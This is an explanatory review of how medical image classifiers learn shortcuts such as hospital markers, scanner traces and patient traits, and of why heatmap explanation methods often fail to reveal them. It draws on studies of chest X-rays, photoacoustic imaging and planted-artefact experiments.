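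The predictions could reflect real patterns, because people who avoid beer may differ from others in age, sex or where they live, and an X-ray can reveal some of this indirectly. Hill told Healthcare in Europe that the algorithm could even learn the year an X-ray was taken. But it would be wrong to conclude that the knee itself shows what someone drinks. That idea is so clearly absurd that nobody would believe a heatmap that highlighted the kneecap. If the researchers had predicted something medically believable, such as future pain, readers could have mistaken the same kind of heatmap for a discovery.

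In a more serious example, Gichoya and colleagues reported in 2022 that networks could recognise patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays and several other kinds of scan. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* calls the accuracy "astonishing" and notes that nobody had known this was possible. Human experts cannot see the signal, as with the brain scans that Achara and colleagues discuss.

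The result shows only that the images contain this information. But if a disease label is more common in one racial group in the training data, a network could use this information as a shortcut that no radiologist could spot by looking at the film. A heatmap helps little, because someone who doesn't know what the sign looks like cannot recognise it when it is highlighted.

### Foundation models and a newer kind of scan

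A foundation model is a large network that developers train on a broad collection of images and then adapt to many tasks. Larger collections don't remove links between diseases, though they might dilute the quirks of any one hospital. *RoentMod* (2026) used an image generator to add signs of one disease to chest X-rays that had none, and then ran existing models, including foundation models, on the original and edited images. Adding one disease also raised the predicted probability of others.

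This could mean that the models had learned which diseases often occur together and were treating one as evidence of another. Some of the effect may be legitimate, since fluid in the lungs and pneumonia can look alike. A generator may also change more than its users intend. But a model that does infer pneumonia from an unrelated finding will tend to miss patients who have pneumonia alone.

Pathology has similar problems because laboratories prepare and scan tissue slides differently. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) examined heatmaps from networks trained on the Camelyon17 tissue collection, chest X-rays and skin photographs. They grouped the heatmaps by where shortcut-related evidence appeared and found several distinct patterns within the same data set, with different error rates. Averaging the heatmaps across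 the whole data set would have blended these patterns.

The most thorough recent case, published in June 2026, is in photoacoustic imaging, which sends laser pulses into tissue and records the resulting ultrasound. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* examined four machines of the same model. Each left its own traces in the images, such as streaks from broken sensors, ring-shaped noise and differences in laser energy.

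The researchers then used calf images from two of the machines, taken from 142 healthy volunteers and 153 patients with narrowed leg arteries. They repaired the known faults by filling in for broken sensors, reducing noise and aligning the depth of the skin. A measure of how strongly the images depended on the machine fell from 0.440 to 0.189, but the score for disease was only 0.043. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* (Knopp, Bender and colleagues, 2025) had already identified patients' sex as a shortcut in this kind of imaging. Sex scored 0.103 after the repairs, so the images still depended more on the machine than on the patient's sex.

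Even after the repairs, a network could identify the machine with an AUROC of 1.0. With all the laser wavelengths, it still scored 0.98 on patches of tissue three millimetres square, about 1% of the original image. Detecting the disease was much harder, with an AUROC of about 0.77, so the machine was an easy shortcut whenever it was linked to the diagnosis.

To measure the effect, the researchers varied the strength of the link between machine and illness in the training data. At a correlation of 0.5, about three quarters of the images from one machine and one quarter from the other would come from patients, if the groups were equal in size. A network trained on such data tended to classify people scanned on one machine as ill and people scanned on the other as healthy. The share of healthy people it classified correctly differed by 50 percentage points between the machines. With no link,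 the difference was 7 points, well within chance. Bias was already evident at a correlation of 0.25, which could easily arise if two clinics see different patients.

The researchers also averaged Grad-CAM heatmaps over a balanced test set. Without the link between machine and diagnosis, the networks relied mainly on the central tissue, where signs of the disease should appear. As the link grew stronger, the highlighted areas shifted towards deep, noisy tissue and the space above the skin. When the machine predicted the diagnosis perfectly, an arc matching the ring-shaped noise stood out. The heatmaps revealed the shortcut, but the researchers could compare them with those from a network trained on the same kind of images without the shortcut, which most developers can't do. The two machines were different versions of the same model, so part of the effect may come from design changes rather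 than variation between identical devices.

### Which shortcuts could a heatmap show?

The cases can be sorted by where the shortcut lies in the image, although the hospital and machine signatures each belong in two groups.

| Where the shortcut lies | Cases | What heatmaps showed |
|---|---|---|
| In a distinct place away from the disease | Surgical ink, the metal token, noise above the skin in photoacoustic images | The shortcut, in all three cases |
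| On or near the relevant anatomy | Chest drains, signs of another disease | The studies found these without heatmaps |
| In no particular place | Scanner and patient data in hip X-rays, race, most of the hospital signature, the machine's traces within tissue | At best a part of the shortcut |

The beer and beans networks are hard to classify because nobody knows exactly what information they used. If they relied on age, sex or the year of the X-ray, they probably belong in the last group.

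Heatmaps were best at revealing shortcuts that lay outside the area a doctor would examine. But in all three of those cases, the researchers had either suspected the shortcut beforehand or trained a network to use it. The chest drain is harder to detect with a heatmap because it runs across the chest, close to the collapsed lung. A coarse heatmap centred on the drain could appear to highlight the disease.

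*Mask of Truth* (2025), which hid different parts of medical images, found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays but no sign of them in the scores for glaucoma, an eye disease. It warns that a heatmap of the eye can highlight the correct region even when the network uses the wrong feature within it.

Researchers used other methods to find shortcuts that had no specific location in the image. They found the hip fracture model's shortcuts by testing it on matched patients, and the pneumonia model's by comparing hospitals. These methods work without anyone recognising the shortcut in an image, but they require records of where each film came from or whom it showed. Badgeley and colleagues note that the largest public X-ray collections lack much of that information, so most researchers who use them could not repeat the hip fracture test.

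## Why can a heatmap look medically sound when the model uses a shortcut?

Where a heatmap points and what a model relies on are separate matters. That gives four combinations, and all of them occur.

| | The model relies on a shortcut | The model relies on no shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| The heatmap highlights anatomy | False reassurance: COVID-19 networks that saw only the lungs but depended on the source of the film | The hoped-for case: photoacoustic networks trained with no link between machine and illness |
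| The heatmap highlights an artefact | Shortcut exposed: cat-and-dog networks trained with a watermark on most of the dogs | False alarm: cat-and-dog networks trained without any watermarks |

The top row covers cases described earlier. After Swaraj and colleagues blacked out everything outside the lungs, their heatmaps lay within the lungs, but Dhont and colleagues found that networks trained on films masked this way still failed on films from another source. Someone who sees only the heatmap can't tell which of the two cells in that row applies.

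The bottom row comes from an experiment on photographs. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the data. In one, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In another it appeared on half of each, and in the third on none. They trained networks on each version and tested them on all three, with these AUROCs:

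| Trained on | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark on half of each | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Watermark on half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Only the networks in the first row had learned the watermark as a shortcut. Clark and colleagues then computed heatmaps with five methods, including integrated gradients, for every test image with and without the watermark. They measured how much importance fell on the watermarked area relative to the whole image. Whether the image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in this measure, while the network's training data explained at most 3%.

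The heatmaps were partly right about the networks trained without watermarks, because the watermark did change those networks' output slightly, as the last row of the table shows. But a developer who took the highlighted watermark as proof of a shortcut would have been mistaken.

### Shortcuts inside the organ

In the simplest case, a heatmap looks medically sound because the shortcut lies over the relevant anatomy. A chest drain crosses the lung it treats, and heart monitor wires run over the heart and ribs. A second disease can have the same effect. When *RoentMod* added a lung mass to normal films, the predictions of a foundation model called Ark+ rose by 20 to 58 percentile points for all the other findings tested. A pneumonia heatmap for such a film would probably highlight the mass, and diseased lung tissue looks like reasonable evidence for pneumonia.

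A heatmap can also highlight the lungs when the shortcut is a global property of the film, such as its brightness. Suppose a model's score is the average brightness of the film, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and one hospital's software raises every brightness value to the power 0.8. This lightens the greys but leaves pure black and pure white unchanged. A lung pixel goes from 0.30 to 0.38 and a bone pixel from 0.80 to 0.84. If integrated gradients is computed with the unprocessed film as the baseline, the lung pixel gets more than twice the attribution of the bone pixel, while the black background and the white lettering get none. The heatmap therefore highlights the lungs, although the model gives every pixel equal weight.

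A heatmap can look medically sound because it shows which regions influenced a prediction, but not which features in those regions did. A highlighted lung could reflect a hazy patch of infection, the exposure of the film, or the size of the patient's chest. In the DenseNet that Chapagai and colleagues tested, the chest typically received about 1.6 times the importance it would have received if importance were spread evenly across the image, whether a positive prediction was right or wrong.

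Comparing heatmaps may work better than judging them by eye when the trait in question isn't visible in the image. In earlier work on Alzheimer's disease, Achara and colleagues compared heatmaps for the disease with heatmaps for sex and race, and concluded from how they aligned that the classifiers were using those traits.

Grad-CAM's coarse grid can also make a small artefact at the edge of an organ look like a finding within it.

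### Two heatmaps of one network

A British benchmark shows how much the choice of method can matter. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection*, Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) trained ten published model designs on 20,515 X-rays from 25 hospital centres. The best, built on a standard network called Xception, had an AUROC of 0.75 on held-out X-rays from the same database and 0.78 on X-rays from Leeds, which they had kept out of training.

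The researchers made heatmaps of films that this network had correctly classified as COVID-19. Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the lower lungs and the borders of the heart. A finer, gradient-based method applied to the same network highlighted similar areas, but also monitor wires, breathing tubes, implanted ports for giving drugs, and written annotations. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM images would have had much less reason to suspect a shortcut.

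Even the heart borders may have given the network a shortcut, because the heart's outline changes with the projection, and 83% of the positive training films were AP, against 65% of the negatives. A rule that called every AP film positive would have scored an AUROC of about 0.59 on those films. The network also produced more false positives on AP films than on PA films, which fits a projection shortcut. However, patients who get AP films tend to be sicker, so other lung diseases could have caused some of those false positives.

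Harkness and colleagues then cropped the films to a rectangle around the lungs and retrained the network. This removed most of the annotations, but the tubes and wires stayed in view and the new heatmaps highlighted them. False alarms on AP films became more frequent.

None of this proves that the network relied on the tubes, because the researchers didn't edit them out to see whether the output changed. Another reason for caution is that the paper lists guided backpropagation among its methods, and this technique tends to highlight sharp edges whatever the network has learned.

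### Heatmaps that draw edges

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) exposed this fault with two randomisation tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first test replaces a network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that depends on that learning should change. The second test trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network can only guess on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

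Guided backpropagation computes the input gradient but sets negative values to zero at each layer on the way back. Its heatmaps stayed nearly the same no matter how many layers the researchers randomised. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation result by the Grad-CAM map. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained recognisable after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers. The pattern of positive and negative values changed almost at once, but people looking at the picture would have missed the change. Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods to an edge detector, a simple filter that needs no training and produces strikingly similar images. On an X-ray, ribs, heart borders, tubes and letters all have sharp edges, so such a method could produce a detailed, anatomical-looking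 heatmap even from an untrained network.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that a heatmap should depend on the model's weights, but argue that randomization tests are a poor way to rank heatmap methods. Several of these researchers had helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which scores badly on such tests. They proved that a heatmap of pure random noise gets an excellent score, because two random patterns never resemble each other. The tests therefore favour noisy methods such as plain gradients.

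Binder and colleagues also pointed out that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the patch can't affect the output, whether or not the top layers are randomised, and a faithful heatmap should leave it blank in both cases. In some designs, connections that bypass a layer carry so much information that randomising that layer barely changes the output. When they instead blurred the highlighted regions and measured how far the output fell, guided backpropagation and LRP did better than the gradient methods.

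These objections weaken the case for discarding a method because its heatmaps change too little, but they don't make a pass more meaningful. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, treats passing as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. For example, after Chapagai and colleagues randomised the output layer of their DenseNet, its Grad-CAM maps had a correlation of only 0.03 with the originals, a clear pass. Yet the original maps were equally concentrated on the chest whether a positive prediction was right or wrong.

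Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment has since revived the concern about edges, this time with fully trained networks. Their heatmaps, including those from LRP, resembled the output of a plain edge filter. The heatmaps also gave the watermark much less importance when the pixel values were reversed so that bright areas had low values. This could matter for X-rays, since Zech and colleagues found that one hospital department stored its films with black and white reversed. But Clark and colleagues discarded the signs of the attributions before comparing them. Binder and colleagues note that integrated gradients passes the layer-by-layer test when the signs are kept, so signed heatmaps might have distinguished the three kinds of network better.

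### Highlighted pixels that don't predict the disease

Even a heatmap that describes a model accurately can raise a false alarm. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, explain this with an example that Haufe and others had introduced in 2014. Pixel 1 contains the disease signal (1 for ill and −1 for healthy) plus some noise. Pixel 2 contains only the noise. On an X-ray, pixel 1 might lie in the lung and pixel 2 in the empty background, with the film's exposure as the noise. Four films could look like this:

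| Patient | Noise | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 1 − pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Ill | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Healthy | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Healthy | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

Pixel 2 takes the same values in ill and healthy patients, so it can't predict illness on its own. But the best model subtracts it from pixel 1, which cancels the noise and gives the right answer every time. The gradient is 1 for pixel 1 and −1 for pixel 2, so a heatmap of absolute values marks them equally. For the first film, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero assigns them 4 and −3.

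Statisticians call pixel 2 a suppressor variable. The noise in the two pixels doesn't have to match exactly. If the noise in pixel 1 and the noise in pixel 2 have a correlation of *c* and standard deviations of *s*₁ and *s*₂, the best weight for pixel 2 is −*cs*₁/*s*₂ times the weight for pixel 1. With a correlation of 0.8 and twice as much noise in pixel 1, the uninformative pixel gets a weight 1.6 times as large as the informative one's, with the opposite sign.

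*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) lists LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients among the methods that give importance to suppressors like pixel 2. Checking a heatmap by removing the highlighted pixels doesn't reveal the problem, because removing pixel 2 makes the predictions worse. The heatmap is faithful to the model, whose formula includes pixel 2, but this doesn't mean that pixel 2 is linked to the disease. A developer who saw the background highlighted might reject this model for using a shortcut, although the model only uses the background to correct for exposure.

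The highlight could still be a useful warning. If another hospital's software turned the background black, pixel 2 would always be zero and the noise would return. The model would then fail at that hospital even though it had not learned a shortcut.

One remedy is to measure how strongly each pixel varies with the model's output across many images. In the table, pixel 2 then gets exactly zero. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) develops a way to reduce such false marks for more complicated models. But the basic version can mislead people looking for shortcuts. If a model uses only a hospital's marker, and most films with the marker also show a lung sign, the lung sign varies with the output too, so the method would highlight the lungs even though the model doesn't use them.

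### What the impossibility theorem proves

Some of these failures follow from the mathematics of the methods. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which appeared in the journal *PNAS* in 2024, asked whether someone can tell from a heatmap how a model would respond if a feature changed. A simple case is a model whose only input is the brightness of a marker. The marker has a brightness of 1 in the film and 0 in the baseline, and integrated gradients gives the following results:

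| How the score changes as brightness rises from 0 to 1 | Attribution | Effect of slightly dimming the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0 to 1 | 1 | Score falls |
| Reaches 1 halfway, then stays there | 1 | None |
| Stays at 0 | 0 | None |
| Reaches 1 halfway, then returns to 0 | 0 | Score rises |

Neither an attribution of 1 nor an attribution of 0 shows whether the model responds to dimming. This is because completeness ties the attribution to the total difference in output between the film and the baseline, while the response to dimming depends on how the model behaves near the actual film.

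The theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and a form of linearity. This linearity means that when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution must depend only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP both qualify. The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes in question, and that the possible models include functions made of a few straight pieces, which ordinary neural networks can represent.

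Suppose someone then uses the attribution to decide between two ways the model might behave within that range. Sensitivity is the share of models with the behaviour in question that the person identifies correctly, and specificity is the share of models without it. In the worst case over all such models, the theorem proves that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

A coin flip achieves 1. One application that Bilodeau and colleagues discuss is whether a model responds to a watermark on an X-ray.

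This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't prove that every heatmap of a real network is useless. Training might rarely produce models like those in the table, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks. On three sets of small images, all the methods they tried performed close to chance, including LIME and plain gradients, which the theorem doesn't cover. But they asked about single pixels, and a letter on an X-ray covers many, so the experiment doesn't show how well heatmaps detect a whole marker.

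Gradients are guaranteed to be correct only about whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and rerunning the model as many times as necessary. They calculate that for a ten-pixel watermark and a model whose output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful response more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

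Later theorems reach similar conclusions from different assumptions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions if the features are correlated, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. Medical shortcuts are often correlated. For example, if a hospital's stamp and lettering style always appear together, two equally accurate networks could rely on different ones.

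### What the reader adds

Heatmaps also mislead because of how people read them. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that a heatmap leaves the doctor to work out what in the highlighted area mattered, and that people tend to assume the model used whatever they would have used. A radiologist who sees a bright patch over a hazy lung will assume the model used the haze, not the film's exposure. This is confirmation bias, and medical expertise may strengthen it, because an expert can find a medical reason for more parts of the image.

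Experts can also reject a correct heatmap. Haufe and colleagues point out that this would happen if a model found a real sign of disease that medicine doesn't yet know about. Agreement with experts therefore can't be the only test of a heatmap.

Authors add further bias when they choose which heatmaps to print. If only 10% of a model's heatmaps highlight the lungs, a test set of 300 films still provides about 30 convincing ones. Averaging all the heatmaps, as Teixeira and colleagues did, removes that choice, but it can hide a shortcut the model uses only occasionally. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) raises this concern about methods that summarise a whole data set directly, and proposes combining the heatmaps of individual images instead.

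Defenders of heatmaps reply that heatmaps are most useful during development. Pfeuffer, Baum and colleagues (2023), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, describe a project in which lung specialists and radiologists worked with developers on a model for viral pneumonia, including COVID-19. In their approach, the experts look at each prediction with its heatmap and can correct either one, so they can correct the highlighted evidence even when the diagnosis is right. The developers then improve the data or retrain the model and repeat the process. Pfeuffer and colleagues argue that this reveals problems that would otherwise appear only when the system failed in practice.

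This is a good answer to the claim that heatmaps are useless, and DeGrave and colleagues' discovery of the shoulder cue supports it. It works best for shortcuts that an expert can recognise as out of place. But if developers correct a network by penalising it for highlighting anything outside the lungs, later heatmaps will tend to highlight the lungs because training rewarded that. The heatmap would then no longer be an independent check, and the network could still be using the contrast of the lung image.

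## Can heatmaps reveal a shortcut nobody suspected?

In the COVID-19 audit, heatmaps revealed the unexpected shoulder cue. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) says more generally that audits with explanation methods have "repeatedly uncovered non-obvious failure modes". But published successes can't show how often heatmaps fail, because nobody can report a shortcut that went unnoticed. To measure the failure rate, researchers need networks with shortcuts that they know about but the people reading the heatmaps don't.

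### Planting a shortcut

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built such networks by planting shortcuts in the training images. They trained networks to judge bone age from hand X-rays, to grade arthritis in knee X-rays, and to tell ten breeds of dog apart. For each task, they added an artefact (a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background) to the training images of a single class. In the hand X-rays, for example, only images in the pre-puberty class had the tag, so a network could learn to treat it as a sign of that class.

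A network trained on such images might still ignore the artefact, so the researchers gave each one a spurious score. They took images without the artefact that the network had assigned to some other class, added the artefact, and calculated

spurious score = (images that switch to the artefact's class) ÷ (all images tested).

If adding the tag makes a network reclassify 135 of 150 hand X-rays as "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. Networks that scored above 0.85 counted as spurious, and those that scored below 0.1 for every class and all three artefacts counted as normal. The test resembles the marker swap in the COVID-19 audit, repeated over a whole set of images. It identifies the faulty networks without using heatmaps, so the heatmaps can be checked against its results. However, the thresholds leave out networks that rely on a shortcut only moderately, which are probably common in practice.

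The researchers then compared heatmaps using the structural similarity index, which is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. They tested input gradients, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image. The table shows the results for the tag on hand X-rays.

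| What the measure tests | Heatmaps compared | Better if | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known shortcut | Spurious network on a tagged film, and an ideal map that marks only the tag | High | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Unknown shortcut | Spurious and normal networks, both on an untagged film | Low | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
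| False alarm | Spurious and normal networks, both on a tagged film | Low | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the ideal map | Normal network on a tagged film, and the ideal map | Low | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

When someone already suspects the tag and looks at a tagged film, the heatmaps highlight it, but they also highlight it for networks that don't use it. With the dog photographs, the gradient maps of normal networks resembled the ideal map slightly more (0.76) than those of spurious networks did (0.71). A developer who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether the network relied on it.

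Adebayo and colleagues don't establish why this happens, but they cite earlier work showing that the gradients of ordinarily trained networks may not indicate which features those networks rely on. The methods may also contribute. Guided backpropagation favours sharp edges, and a tag has many of them. Integrated gradients were computed with a black baseline, which favours bright lettering. A "normal" network may also respond to the tag a little and still have a spurious score of 0, because the score counts only changes of class.

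The measure for unknown shortcuts simulates a developer who has only untagged films. If the maps of a spurious and a normal network look alike on those films, the developer can't use them to detect the shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods fail this test. The similarity of 0.75 for guided backpropagation supports that conclusion. The other three methods had similarities between 0.32 and 0.42 across all three kinds of image, which is weak on the researchers' own scale, so the maps did differ. But two normal networks trained from different random starting weights might produce maps that differ just as much. Without that comparison, the figures can't show whether the maps could reveal a shortcut.

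For the blurred background, even the test for a known shortcut gave low values, between 0.13 and 0.35 across methods and image types. This is consistent with heatmaps having difficulty showing global shortcuts, although the blur did have a specific location. The result is less certain than the one for the tag, because another table in the appendix gives values of 0.49 to 0.92 for blur on hand X-rays, and it appears to measure the same quantity.

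### Would people notice?

The same study tested two kinds of explanation that don't use heatmaps. Concept scores, computed with a method called TCAV, measure how much a class score rises when the network's internal features move towards a concept, such as the wrist or a hospital tag, that the user defines with example images. When the researchers tested for the tag, the stripes and the blur, the scores detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. The scores for ordinary concepts, such as the finger joints, didn't reveal a problem.

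The other method ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. When a network relied on the tag, more of the most influential training images for a tagged test film were also tagged. But a developer has to choose a tagged film and then notice what the influential images have in common.

To see whether software could suggest the concepts instead, Adebayo and colleagues tried the first step of a concept-discovery method, which cuts images into segments automatically. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

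They then asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model. The researchers told one group about possible shortcuts and did not tell the other. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, concept scores, influential training images or only the predictions. They rated whether they would recommend the model on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings.

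| What participants saw | Normal model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Spurious model, uninformed | Spurious model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No method led uninformed participants to conclusively reject the spurious model. Among informed participants, only those shown concept scores rejected it. That makes sense, because a concept score for the shortcut is labelled with the shortcut's name, while readers of a heatmap have to spot the shortcut themselves.

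The explanations may have helped uninformed participants a little, since their median rating of the spurious model was 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without. But a one-point difference is hard to interpret here, because informed participants who saw only predictions rated the spurious model one point higher than the normal one.

An earlier experiment, in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), gave somewhat better results. It placed all the dogs in front of a bamboo forest and all the birds in front of the sky. Participants gave the resulting model median ratings of 2 with gradients, 2 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. Some still recommended it, and participants overall rejected it less convincingly than models with other kinds of fault. A highlighted forest is probably easier to notice than a highlighted tag. Neither experiment asked people to judge X-rays,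 so they don't show how clinicians would have done.

### A trained detector in place of a human reader

A heatmap may contain signs of a shortcut that people fail to notice. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested for such signs by replacing the human reader with another network, which had to decide from a heatmap whether the network that produced it had a shortcut.

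The researchers used two collections of computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, and added one of three artefacts to the images, either a small square, a stripe, or noise covering the whole image. For each artefact, they trained 100 networks with the shortcut and 100 without. They trained the detector to tell the two kinds apart using the explanations from 70 networks of each kind, then tested it on the other 30 of each. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, so 0.5 means the explanations contain no information the detector can use.

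| Planted shortcut | dSprites, all images | dSprites, other classes without the artefact | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, other classes without the artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

These results are for integrated gradients. The "other classes" columns are the most surprising, because those images did not contain the artefact or belong to the class it marked in training. People could see nothing unusual in the 3dshapes heatmaps for these images, yet the detector was almost always right. The detector also did better than chance when it used influential training images or concepts extracted from the network.

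Cardozo and colleagues also criticised the similarity measures. They created ideal, noisy and pure noise heatmaps for a network with a planted stripe. On the test for a known shortcut, the ideal maps scored 1.000 and the pure noise 0.965, so the measure barely separated them. The detector separated them clearly, with an accuracy of 0.82 for the ideal maps and 0.51 for the pure noise. Adebayo and colleagues had found a similarity near zero between random images, so the measure presumably depends a good deal on how the noise is made and scaled.

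However, the detector was trained on 140 networks, each labelled as having the shortcut or not, while a developer has only one network, or perhaps a few, and no labels. The detector may also have responded to some side effect of training on altered images rather than to the shortcut itself, in which case it would be of little use for finding a different shortcut. The experiment therefore shows that heatmaps can contain evidence of a shortcut, but it doesn't give developers a way to recognise that evidence when the shortcut is unknown.

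### A better result on chest X-rays

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion about explanations, this time with chest X-rays. They planted three types of confounder and tested five methods that explain an existing network, along with Attri-Net, a classifier designed to be interpretable. SHAP and Attri-Net did best, and the researchers judged that both could reliably identify faulty behaviour.

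Attri-Net produces a map for each disease and bases its prediction on that map. It also provides a typical map for each class, which summarizes the features the model uses to predict that class. In a later experiment, *Attri-Net* (2024) added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to CheXpert X-rays that showed an enlarged heart. The text was clearly legible in the summary map for that condition.

The text was also faintly visible in the map for oedema, a build-up of fluid, although the researchers had not planted it there. They suggest that the two conditions are correlated, in which case many of the oedema films would have carried the text too. Someone unaware of the text could have found it by looking at a single picture. That probably worked because the text was always in much the same place. A laterality marker that moves from film to film would blur in such a summary, and a difference in contrast would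 have no outline to recognise.

Much of the apparent contradiction between the studies comes from what the reader of the explanation knew. Sun and colleagues had planted the confounders themselves, so they knew what a correct explanation should show. Adebayo and colleagues similarly tested for a known shortcut, and their results for the tag were also fairly good. Cardozo and colleagues' detector had labelled examples of the fault. The uninformed participants in the user study had neither advantage and did worst.

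The findings still conflict on whether heatmaps of images without the artefact can warn of a shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that they can't, but the detector did find a warning in such heatmaps. The weak similarity scores Adebayo and colleagues reported are compatible with either answer. The detector's success varied greatly even between two sets of simple shapes, so its results can't show which answer holds for X-rays.

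### Pooling many heatmaps

Reading heatmaps one at a time is also a slow way to find a shortcut that affects only some images. Several methods therefore combine the heatmaps of a whole test set. They differ mainly in how much the user must know beforehand.

The oldest such method is spectral relevance analysis, which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019. It computes a heatmap for every image with layer-wise relevance propagation, shrinks the heatmaps, and groups similar ones into clusters. As *DORA* (2022) describes, a person then inspects the clusters. The best-known shortcut found this way was a watermark on about 20% of the horse pictures in a standard photograph collection. The user doesn't need labels for the shortcut or a theory about it, but must be able to recognise it in a cluster.

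The method groups maps by where the highlights are, however, and not by what lies under them. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* argues that a watermark that moved around would probably end up in several clusters, one for each position. Hospital markers on X-rays move around too. The paper's own method, segment attribution tables, avoids this by naming the parts of each image. A separate segmentation network outlines parts such as "eyes", "mane" and "watermark". For each part, the program calculates

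average importance = (sum of the heatmap values inside the part) ÷ (number of pixels in the part).

It takes the absolute value of the result and ranks the parts within each image. For each named part, it then averages the values or ranks over all images that contain that part, so the position of the watermark makes no difference.

To test the method, the researchers trained networks to tell horses from zebras and put watermarks in random corners of some of the zebra pictures, varying the share that had one. The watermark clearly stood out in the table once about 15% of the zebra pictures had one. Accuracy on clean and watermarked test images stayed fairly close up to a share of 25%, where the difference was 3.6 percentage points. The shortcut was therefore visible in the table before it had much effect on accuracy.

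That result is useful, particularly because the test compared networks trained with different shares of watermarks. A high rank in a single network would have been weaker evidence, since Clark and colleagues found that heatmaps highlight watermarks even when the network never learned them as a shortcut. But the researchers had set the segmentation network to look for a watermark. It can also segment an image without being given a target, which might catch an unsuspected object, but they didn't test that here. Scanner noise or exposure can't be made into a named segment.

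### Comparing three networks

OSCAR, which Achara and colleagues published in December 2025, can test for shortcuts that people cannot see. But the user must suspect a particular trait, such as the patient's sex, and have it recorded for the images. The method then compares three networks: the one under audit, one trained to make the same diagnosis on data in which the trait is balanced, and one trained to predict the trait itself.

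The program computes a heatmap from each network for every test image, divides the maps into regions, and ranks the regions by average importance. Taking the median rank over all images gives each network a single profile. A regression then predicts the audited network's profile from the reference network's, and another does the same for the trait network. What the regressions can't predict is left over as residuals, *e*, and OSCAR's main measure is

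*ρ* = correlation between *e*(audited) and *e*(trait).

Suppose the audited network and the network that predicts sex both give the lower chest much more importance than the reference network's profile would predict. That raises *ρ*. A high *ρ* suggests that the audited network differs from the reference by using the regions that reveal the trait.

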